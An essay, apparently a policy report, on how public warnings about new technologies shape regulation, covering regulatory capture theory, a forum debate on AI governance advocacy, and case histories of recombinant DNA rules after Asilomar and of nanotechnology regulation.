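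Yandle set out the theory more fully sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, where he argues that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on getting the law passed. The Baptists then monitor whether the authorities enforce the law, so the bootleggers don't have to.

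However, the two groups want different things from the law. Baptists might be glad to ban drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would support only a ban on legal sales, because a ban on drinking would ruin their trade. A campaigner who cares about the principle and leaves the details to others may therefore get a law that has the right title but doesn't do what the campaigner wanted.

Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning its smoke. Even stations that needed scrubbers less because they burned low-sulphur coal had to install them. Most environmental groups supported the requirement, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, who benefited because clean western coal lost much of its advantage. The scrubber requirement looks like capture, but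 the same amendments also required the EPA to protect the ozone layer, which does not.

A public warning can persuade people that there ought to be a law, but few of them will read the bill, and the companies know the most about the technology and hold much of the evidence. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) examines American health and safety standards and finds that companies sometimes seek stricter standards for their own products, and get them by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. A company might, for instance, provide evidence against an old product that competitors have learned to copy, just as it launches a new one that they can't.

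Yandle also cites the protection of the northern spotted owl, but this example shows how easy it is to overuse the theory. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the price of lumber soared and the company's quarterly profit rose 81 percent to $86.6 million. Weyerhaeuser gained from the rules, but that does not prove it had anything to do with them. Almost any regulation will help somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some.

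Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists make this mistake constantly. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that somebody could show it to be wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. That the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

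Few cases provide good evidence that public alarm led to regulation that protected an industry. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal commission that regulated railways. He wrote that it satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to see things as the railways did. His letter clearly describes how public alarm might protect an industry, and writers on regulatory capture have quoted it ever since. But Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected, not what the commission went on to do.

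Carpenter and Moss make a similar complaint about cotton dust. Large textile companies stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on it once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi presumed that they wanted the expense to keep out new competitors. He may be right, but rules also survive because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public likes them. Carpenter and Moss find the evidence of intent incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest to a proven American case.

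In the earlier battery law example, the test distinguishes capture from premature regulation. If the manufacturers' association chose a weak text on purpose, and legislators would otherwise have passed a stronger one, this is capture. If the legislators' own staff had written the same law because they did not understand batteries, it would be premature regulation, and excluding the manufacturers from the drafting would not have improved it.

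Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. The battery law shows weak capture, provided that preventing 10 fires is worth the cost of the safety plans. But if the law was passed instead of the licensing scheme, the public was worse off than it would have been under that scheme, even if it was better off than with no law.

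Industries can also capture policy by dismantling regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think much of the recent concern about capture is about this kind, whereas Stigler worried about rules that kept competitors out. Federal preemption of state laws can be one way to dismantle regulation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. If a warning leads several states to act, companies may start to want a mild national law that overrides the state laws.

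Companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public, so requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept this and think that false accusations are currently the bigger problem. The public interest is also hard to define. In a separate ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests taking it from the statutes that Congress has passed and asking whether an agency has departed from them. This works well for agencies, but it doesn't help when companies are accused of shaping the statute itself.

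Even a proven case of capture would not show that the warning caused it. Stigler's reasoning suggests that warnings make capture less likely, because industries get their way when voters are not paying attention, and a warning makes people pay attention. He also observed that the political process lets powerful outsiders into an industry's deliberations. The companies would presumably have had at least as much influence over a law that nobody else was watching. Warnings can make capture worse only if they create pressure for a quick law without any scrutiny of its text, as they did in the battery example.

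Where this happens, drafts of the bill should move towards positions that the companies took in their comments or meetings, and some of the companies should endorse it. Yandle lists provisions that should raise suspicion, including exemptions for existing facilities, stricter rules for new ones, and requirements to use a particular technology when a limit on harm would do. These provisions are only reasons to investigate, since an exemption may exist just because old equipment is expensive to alter.

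### Warnings provoke opposition

Some of the people who fear a backlash want strict regulation themselves. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* is a forum post by someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone and that governments should prevent this. It describes several ways in which campaigns could make such a catastrophe harder to prevent. Its author has since added two notes reporting a change of mind, and states in the second that the post no longer fully represents their views, but the arguments are still worth considering.

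Warning people about a powerful technology can also make them want it. If a campaigner tells officials that AI could break into any computer, hoping they will restrict it, defence officials may conclude that their country should have it first. The post's author expected intelligence agencies to hear the points about capability "ten times louder" than the points about danger. Companies and investors can react the same way, and some people in the field think early warnings about powerful AI helped to inspire the race to build it.

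A warning about a technology can advertise its power and prompt a government to build it, as the American government built the atomic bomb after Leó Szilárd's warning. Szilárd's warning was private, so the case doesn't favor quiet advice over public campaigns. If anything, when officials hear about a powerful technology in secret, fewer people can object if they decide to build it. Warnings also matter less as advertising once a technology is famous, because people already know it is powerful, though a new claim about what it could do in a war might still attract money.

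The greater concern in the post is laws that address the wrong danger. Suppose campaigners think the real problem is AI that escapes human control, but they talk to legislators about bioweapons and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) because these sound more reasonable. The legislators pass a law, and companies satisfy it by spending heavily on preventing jailbreaks while they go on building more powerful systems. When the campaigners return to explain that the real problem was loss of control, the legislators feel misled. By then, officials and companies have also organised themselves around the existing law, which makes it harder to change.

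The author recommended explaining the danger of extinction directly and thought that politicians could understand it. If that is right, a campaign does harm by hiding its main concern, and a louder but more honest campaign might do better than a discreet one.

Other users of the forum disagreed. One argued that campaigners who work on more palatable policies gain experience and contacts that will help them push for stronger ones later. Another thought that even a flawed law helps establish AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight. In this user's illustration, there is an 80 percent chance that AI advances gradually enough for people to see accidents and respond. Imperfect regulation has a 50 percent chance of working in that case and no chance otherwise, so it succeeds 40 percent of the time, while a more radical policy has a 5 percent chance in either case. The author maintained that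 small delays achieve nothing if alignment remains unsolved, and that visible accidents may lead governments to invest in dangerous systems as well as regulate them. The disagreement is mostly about how AI will develop, so evidence about past campaigns could settle only part of it.

Warnings can also tie an issue to one political party. If the best-known campaigners all belong to one side, legislators on the other may oppose a bill they would have accepted from somebody else. A rule that does pass may last only until the next election, as President Biden's executive order on AI did. Warnings do not always divide the parties, however. Federal agencies proposed the aerosol ban under a Republican president, Gerald Ford, and issued it under a Democrat, Jimmy Carter. And because the parties already disagree about regulation in general, it is hard to tell whether a campaign caused a partisan division.

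The most familiar backlash comes from the industry. Once a proposal becomes famous, a company that might otherwise have ignored it may hire lobbyists, pay for advertisements or fund opposing candidates, as investors in AI have done through super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections). An industry can usually outspend the campaigners, so giving it an early reason to organise may be a mistake.

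But pressure can also divide an industry. In 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases. Yandle reports that the campaign group Friends of the Earth claimed the credit, but also that Shell was promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, and that the protocol would have hurt coal more than gas. The CFC industry organised against Molina and Rowland but still lost the fight over aerosols. Industry opposition is therefore a drawback of a campaign, but it doesn't show that the campaign has failed.

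Finally, advocates can lose credibility. The post describes a campaign group that predicted on its website that criminals would probably use AI to hack almost everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. The author objected that software makers could use the same AI to find and fix the flaws in their products first, and that criminals have little reason to shut down the internet. A legislator who asked a security expert about the website might have dismissed everything else the group said. The group changed the page after the author complained.

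An accurate forecast can still damage the forecaster's credibility. Suppose a scientist warns that a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. Even if the scientist is right, the chance of five years without a disaster is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and after those five years many people will remember the warning as a false alarm. Stating the probability helps, though newspapers may leave it out. Advocates who say that a disaster is imminent take a bigger risk, because opponents can quote them if it doesn't happen soon.

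These mechanisms are all plausible, but the post's author acknowledged that the evidence for them consisted of "handwavy models" and personal experience. The main problem with the argument is that companies oppose costly rules whether or not anyone has campaigned for them. Even if an agency proposed the same rule quietly, it would have to publish it for comment, and the industry would find out then. Campaigners accused of causing a backlash can reasonably reply that they met opposition because they had finally proposed something that would work. They may also make other people's proposals look moderate by comparison.

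If warnings cause a backlash, opposition should grow after prominent ones, even before there is a bill to oppose, and opponents should direct their advertisements and donations against the campaigners and their allies. Legislators who had supported similar rules should change sides once the issue becomes well known. It would be especially strong evidence if the same companies accepted a rule in one state but fought it in another that had a loud campaign, although campaigners may have been loudest where they already expected resistance.

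## Recombinant DNA: whether scientists' warnings brought on law or held it off

Biologists in the early 1970s made recombinant DNA using enzymes that cut the molecule at particular points. One enzyme, EcoRI, left "sticky" ends that joined readily to any other DNA it had cut. A researcher could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The researcher then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the gene whenever it divided. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. They feared that a bacterium carrying a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory and spread.

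### Private warnings and a public one

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), Berg saw no real danger at first. But he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn.

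Other quiet efforts achieved less. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, had found hybrid viruses he considered hazardous, and he persuaded the NIH to share them only with researchers who signed an agreement about precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of these researchers did not keep to the agreement. In January 1973 Berg organised a first meeting at Asilomar, on tumour viruses, and the press was not invited. The participants outlined safety precautions, and Lewis left feeling less concerned. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

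That June, biologists at another conference heard that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had used EcoRI to join two plasmids. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and published their request in *Science*. The Academy turned to Berg, whose small committee wrote the letter of July 1974 and announced it at a press conference. In the letter, the committee asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

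Everybody observed this moratorium, although many scientists protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A public request with no penalty had bound people better than Lewis's signed agreements. Publicity probably helped, since a laboratory that broke the pause would have embarrassed itself in front of the whole field. The request also came from some of the field's most eminent members and was to last only until the meeting.

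### Four days at Asilomar

Berg chose the participants himself, about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the audience on the first morning that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The scientists found it hard to agree. One working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, while James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without any such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment" as a way forward, which meant working with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

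On the third day, an open letter from Science for the People, an outside left-wing group whose members included molecular biologists, challenged the scientists' right to decide. The group argued that the profession could not regulate the work wisely by itself, and it wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

The lawyers who spoke that evening were harder to ignore. Alexander Capron told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision, which they were not competent to make. Roger Dworkin explained negligence and also strict liability, under which someone can owe damages without having been careless. He added in passing that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. Fredrickson writes that these predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they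 could finish what they had begun.

The organisers spent the night drafting a statement. Late the next morning Berg asked for a show of hands, and only four or five people voted against it. They included Watson and Cohen; Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording. The next day, 28 February 1975, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

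The scientists' warning led very directly to binding rules. No accident had occurred, and the committee that adopted the rules existed because the scientists had requested it in their 1974 letter. The lawyers' evening session also lends some support to the theory that groups regulate themselves to avoid being regulated by law. Fear of outside control may explain why the scientists agreed on the last morning, but it doesn't explain the moratorium well, because they had called it before Congress took any interest.

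Time's *Doomsday* reported that newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA until Asilomar and then ran frightening headlines, and that Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. Kennedy objected to the procedure as well as the hazard. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) quotes his complaint that the scientists were making public policy and that "they were making it in private".

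### How the NIH guidelines worked

The advisory committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into full guidelines. Fredrickson, the new NIH director, then insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set minimum containment levels for each type of experiment on two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the bacterium.

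| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
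| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

The scales reinforced each other. If someone in a P3 laboratory spilled a billion EK2 bacteria, about ten could survive outside, and those would still have to get past the air system.

Like the interim rules, the guidelines bound only laboratories that depended on federal money. The NIH paid for most of the research, and other federal agencies soon agreed to apply the guidelines to the work they supported, but companies could still ignore them. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could extend the guidelines to all research in the country, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

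The guidelines' other serious defect was that nobody had written a procedure for changing them. Within six months they clearly needed revision, partly because the drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the K-12 strain was to start an epidemic. But to revise them, the NIH had to hold hearings, publish drafts and satisfy a newly attentive cabinet secretary. Environmentalists also sued, including one group that wanted to stop all recombinant DNA research. The guidelines stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years, even though Fredrickson had avoided the formal procedures of a regulatory agency so that he could adjust the rules quickly.

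### Cambridge

In February 1976 Harvard announced a public meeting about the building work for a planned P3 laboratory in a brief notice among a local newspaper's classified advertisements. *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that the notice mentioned tumours, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA. Few people came, but several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and scientists worried about its safety invited a city councillor to observe the university's own review. In June a Boston weekly ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard".

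The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years. He called a hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month research moratorium, which it then extended by four months. Later accounts often describe the moratorium as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written by people closely involved, lists only the experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories.

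It also appointed a review board of residents, among them a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The council accepted nearly all their recommendations in February 1977 by nine votes to none, with even Vellucci in favour.

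The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it. It required EK2 bacteria in all P3 laboratories and prohibited experiments the NIH considered too hazardous for that combination. Institutions had to try to detect whether the bacteria were living in their workers and include a member of the community on their safety committees. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

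Scientists' warnings helped to produce this law, but the scientists who took them to city hall were mostly local dissidents. The NIH sent Maxine Singer to Cambridge to explain the research and its benefits. Vellucci's long quarrel with Harvard also mattered, as did the classified notice, which made the university seem to hope nobody would ask questions.

### The laws that passed

Congress enacted none of the legal controls on recombinant DNA proposed in the 1970s, but some local governments adopted their own. The National Library of Medicine states that none of the many federal, state and local proposals became law, which is true only of Congress. The library's own catalogue note describes how the Cambridge ordinance went beyond the NIH guidelines. Spivak and colleagues list five more towns that adopted rules: Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, and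 Princeton in New Jersey. Ann Arbor, Michigan, took up the question before Cambridge but passed nothing.

Two states also passed laws. Maryland's responded directly to the gap for private companies. In the preamble to *Recombinant DNA Research* (Maryland General Assembly, 1977), legislators complained that many laboratories were doing "very volatile research" without having to meet even minimal safety standards. The act, which the governor approved in May 1977, required researchers to obtain a licence and comply with the NIH guidelines. Anyone who wilfully worked without a licence risked a penalty of up to $1,000 a day. The act was to lapse after five years, or as soon as Congress passed a law of its own.

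New York's governor vetoed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the state enacted a different law the next year. In a memorandum to laboratories, Axelrod (1979) explained that anyone working with recombinant DNA in New York, in industry as well as at universities, now needed a certificate from the health commissioner. The biologists who lobbied for the veto therefore delayed regulation by about a year. They may also have made it milder, since the regulations under the new law closely followed the NIH guidelines. *2016 New York Laws* (New York State, 2016) shows that the law was still in force in 2016, by which time it prohibited towns from adding their own rules.

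Maryland and New York, like Cambridge, borrowed their standards from the NIH, so self-governance supplied the text of these laws, though it might have been expected to make them seem unnecessary. The borrowing also reduced the danger of premature regulation. Cambridge adopted the guidelines along with "any amendment thereof", and New York's health commissioner had to update the state's regulations whenever the NIH changed its own, so both places could relax their rules as scientists learned more. New York's law did not provide for exemptions, however, so when the NIH exempted many harmless experiments just before the state's regulations took effect, officials had to invent a special certificate for them.

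### Why Congress passed nothing

Kennedy's first bill, in 1975, would have created a commission to study new biomedical science in general. Two Republicans co-sponsored it, and it passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. Later bills were harsher. One would have imposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison sentences. Counts of the bills vary. Spivak and colleagues find 14 distinct bills from late 1976 to 1978, Distillations gives 16, and Fredrickson mentions 12 in the 1977–78 Congress.

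Kennedy's 1977 bill, the best known, would have set up the independent commission to license laboratories. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the commission could have sent inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* in August 1977 that more than two dozen scientific groups had agreed on a set of principles in response. The groups disliked the penalties, the new bureaucracy and the number of seats for non-biologists.

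But most of these scientists were not trying to prevent a federal law, and many had asked Congress for one that spring because different towns were starting to write different rules. The groups thought a rival House bill fit most of their principles, since it left regulation to the health department, which included the NIH, and gave researchers substantial representation on local committees.

Harvard went further and drafted its own bill. It wanted federal law to preempt local rules, so that Cambridge and other towns could not impose stricter ones. Chira's *Playing to Win* quotes a congressional aide who called the resulting House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Harvard had earlier withdrawn its support from another bill when an amendment weakened the preemption clause. Kennedy insisted that towns should remain free to set stricter rules. In Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, aides name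 this disagreement as a possible reason for the confusion around the Senate bill.

The Harvard bill is the closest thing in this history to regulatory capture, since Harvard wanted to escape local rules and wrote a national bill to override them. It would be hard to prove that the bill would have harmed the public, because uniform rules had advantages and would have covered private companies for the first time. A White House adviser nevertheless said the administration would hate to override Cambridge's "liveable compromise".

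The hazard also looked smaller over time. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the bills were moving forward just as many of the scientists who had first raised the alarm became convinced the work was safe. In June 1977, experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli* and concluded that the K-12 strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. By February 1978, Berg counted more than 250 studies that had used recombinant DNA with no sign of harm.

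Critics suspected the NIH of relaxing its guidelines to prevent legislation. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Chira that Fredrickson had said at a meeting that he wanted the revisions approved before any legislation took effect. An NIH spokesman replied that work on the revisions had begun before anyone drafted the current bills. The dates support him, since the advisory committee started its revision in January 1977 and the first of that Congress's bills arrived in February. The prospect of a law may still have made the NIH hurry later on.

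The scientists' own guidelines helped hold off a federal law by reassuring legislators that somebody was in charge. But they also created the most obvious reason for a statute, because once universities had to follow safety rules, it looked strange that drug companies did not. When the revised guidelines came out in December 1978, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to extend them to industry under powers they already had. Fredrickson thought this was a promising alternative to a new law. By then Kennedy had dropped his bill. The guidelines were therefore one of several reasons no federal law passed, and the evidence of safety and the quarrel over preemption were probably at least as important.

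The new guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment levels for others and finally included a procedure for further changes. The advisory committee also gained more members who were not scientists. Over the next two years, some of Asilomar's organisers proposed abolishing the committee and making the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee.

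### Britain and the European Community

In Britain, the Medical Research Council appointed a working party to decide how to respond to the 1974 letter. The first British rules came at about the same time as the American ones. The British started with minimum rules and let them develop case by case, whereas the Americans wrote a detailed code in advance.

By about 1990, statutory authority over recombinant DNA in Britain belonged to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, and the environment ministry. The Asilomar scientists had been horrified when Dworkin suggested that their own labor department might get this kind of power. Meanwhile, the European Community had drafted two directives, one on the contained use of modified organisms and the other on their release into the environment, and expected every member state to pass matching laws.

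A public warning followed by self-imposed rules therefore does not prevent legislation. The NIH's control of research money may help explain why Congress passed nothing, since it let the government enforce rules without a statute. The European directives are weaker evidence that warnings bring law sooner. They came about fifteen years after the Berg letter, when companies wanted to sell modified organisms and not just study them, so Europe might well have regulated these products without the warning.

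The comparison also gives little support to the fear that statutes would lock in excessive caution. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that several industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their rules roughly in parallel.

### Three ways of remembering Asilomar

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by describing three competing accounts of the original conference. People remember it as a model of responsible self-governance, as a needless disruption of science, or as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

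The first account fits the early events well. The scientists stopped their own experiments before anybody had been hurt or any legislator had threatened them, and they accepted restrictions that slowed their work. Self-governance worked less well once there was money to be made. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the plan. Yi also describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. The scientists never governed themselves entirely, because the government enforced the rules through its funding of laboratories.

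Several participants came to hold the second view. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. In March 1977 Berg told a television interviewer that speaking out had been right at the time, but he would not say whether he would do it again. That year he told a senator the experience had been "nightmarish and disastrous". He had spent months travelling to council meetings and hearings to defend research he had been among the first to question.

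The restrictions did limited damage to science. Harvard researchers said that Californians beat them to a discovery because of the Cambridge moratorium. One Harvard biologist moved his work to another laboratory, and Biogen, a new biotechnology company, built its first major laboratory in Geneva. Walters estimates that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most. He blames the lack of a procedure for revising the rules more than the caution of the original rules, which suggests that the same warning could have delayed research much less. He thinks the caution was prudent, given what anyone knew in 1975.

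Local law may even have helped the industry. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen's laboratory in Cambridge poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink while the company was seeking the city's permission to grow bacteria on a much larger scale. Biogen's president sampled water from nearby drains. *Asilomar Goes Underground* uses the incident to show how exposed such companies were to their neighbours' fears, which helps explain why they welcomed local rules. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had adopted such rules. Boston also has many universities and hospitals, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed to the industry's success there.

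A good deal of evidence supports the third account. Berg controlled the guest list, the conference ignored the letter from Science for the People, and scientists later fought to keep non-biologists off the committees that would supervise them. But a group that simply wanted to avoid regulation would hardly have asked a government agency to write guidelines, or supported a House bill that gave those guidelines the force of law. The scientists resisted control by outsiders much more consistently than they resisted rules.

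Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientists learned from Asilomar to secure their autonomy by regulating themselves. He thinks this won the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually produced "reactive distrust". Walters believes instead that people trusted scientists more because the scientists had raised the alarm before there was any evidence of harm. He contrasts them with the officials who gave false reassurance about contaminated blood in the early years of AIDS.

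Walters and Hurlbut could both be right, since Walters praises the warning and Hurlbut criticises the decision to let scientists settle how to respond to it. Cambridge offers some support for each of them. Residents were angry that Harvard had nearly settled the matter without them, but a board of ordinary citizens, given months to study the question, approved the research. It is much harder to show that Asilomar caused distrust decades later, because the public has had many other reasons since 1975 to change its mind about scientists.

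The organisers of the 2025 meeting responded to the criticism by inviting regulators, social scientists, artists and 60 younger participants. Scientists may also no longer be able to repeat what they did in 1974. Imperiale, a researcher, told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people could do such work then, so it could be kept more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widely available, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide how to use them.

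## Nanotechnology: what warnings achieved without a major accident

Nanotechnology means making and using materials and devices whose parts measure between about 1 and 100 nanometres. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide. Familiar substances can become stronger, lighter or more reactive at this scale, which is why companies want them. The same changes mean that a chemical that is safe in its ordinary form may not be safe at the nanoscale.

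Warnings about nanotechnology described two unrelated dangers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, from individual molecules. If the copies escaped, they might consume the living world and turn it into "grey goo". Toxicologists worried about particles that factories were already making for products such as sunscreen. They knew little about what these particles would do in a lung or a river.

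No disaster has confirmed either fear. In March 2006 about a hundred Germans fell ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but officials found that it contained no nanoparticles. Nanotechnology is therefore a good test of what warnings can do on their own. It also offers some evidence on whether speculative warnings undermine practical ones, as some people say warnings about extinction from AI undermine warnings about its present harms.

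### What the fear of grey goo produced

Drexler's idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote an essay in *Wired* urging researchers to give up some work in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, about a swarm of predatory nanomachines, came out in November 2002. British newspapers soon reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

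Many chemists thought such machines were impossible. One of them was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley argued that a machine could not build things by placing atoms one at a time. He said that the atoms around a reaction all affect one another, so the machine would need more "fingers" than there is room for, and that the fingers would stick to the atoms they held.

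Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already use molecular machines to build proteins. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water, which rules out many useful materials. Drexler said his machines would instead press reactive molecules together mechanically. Neither persuaded the other, and Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children".

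President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange appeared. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. It also required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their possible release. American law came no closer than this to addressing grey goo, and the study placed no restrictions on anyone.

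Drexler's vision of molecular manufacturing may have done more to promote nanotechnology than to restrain it. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that legislators had this vision in mind when they talked about the industrial potential of nanotechnology, rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, the idea that alarmed Joy also helped the field get funding. But the magazine sided with Drexler on the science, and Congress rarely needs such a vision to support research funding.

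In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that roam freely and copy themselves. Fear of such machines faded without any government writing a binding rule about them.

### What the concern about particles produced

In July 2002, the ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002), the group cited a claim made at an EPA meeting that nanoparticles were showing up in the livers of research animals.

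ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) discussed particles and grey goo in separate sections, but the group campaigned on both. It now wanted to stop the sale of new nanomaterials and all research on molecular manufacturing. Officials and other observers told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that the group's questions were important but its recommendations were misguided. That April, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) concentrated on particles. The group complained that neither Europe nor North America seemed to have rules protecting the workers who made them or the people who bought them.

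No government adopted the moratorium, but the British government responded to the controversy. Its science minister, Lord Sainsbury, was determined to keep nanotechnology from becoming another media scare like the one over GM food. In June 2003 the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. According to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005), the aim was a regulatory system that would address public concerns while letting the technology develop. Corporate Watch (2004), which campaigns against corporate power, suspected that Sainsbury simply wanted eminent scientists to declare nanotechnology safe.

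In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering left grey goo to an annex and saw no case for the moratorium that the ETC Group had demanded. However, they recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances even when the same chemical was already on sale in larger pieces. They also wanted factories and laboratories to handle the particles as if they were hazardous, and manufacturers to name them in lists of ingredients. Governments that would never have accepted a moratorium now had a list of measures they could adopt.

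Money for safety research came more slowly. The British government declined to pay for the dedicated research centre the academies had recommended. In the United States, official budgets put environmental, health and safety research at roughly 3 percent of federal nanotechnology spending in the mid-2000s and about 5 percent by 2010. These shares depend on what counts as safety research. Andrew Maynard, a physicist at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, reviewed the 2005 projects and found only about $11 million for work highly relevant to risk, or around 1 percent of the total.

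### The binding rules

| Date | Place | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Berkeley, California | Facilities must disclose what they know about the toxicity of their nanoparticles and how they handle them |
| November 2009 | European Union | Cosmetics makers must label nanomaterials and notify the European Commission of them; these duties began in 2013 |
| 2013 | France | Companies must make yearly declarations to a national register |
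| January 2017 | United States | Companies must make a one-time report to the EPA on each nanoscale form of certain chemicals |

Berkeley's city council adopted an ordinance on manufactured nanoparticles, proposed by its environmental advisory commission. Bergeson (2007), in *City of Berkeley Issues Manufactured Nanoscale Material Reporting Guidance*, dates the adoption to 12 December 2006. The ordinance covers particles with at least one dimension under 100 nanometres. Facilities that make or use these particles must explain how they will monitor, contain and dispose of them, but need only report toxicity "to the extent known", so a company that has run no tests has little to disclose. The revised code in City of Berkeley's *Amending the Berkeley Hazardous Materials and Waste Management Code* (2024) keeps the requirement.

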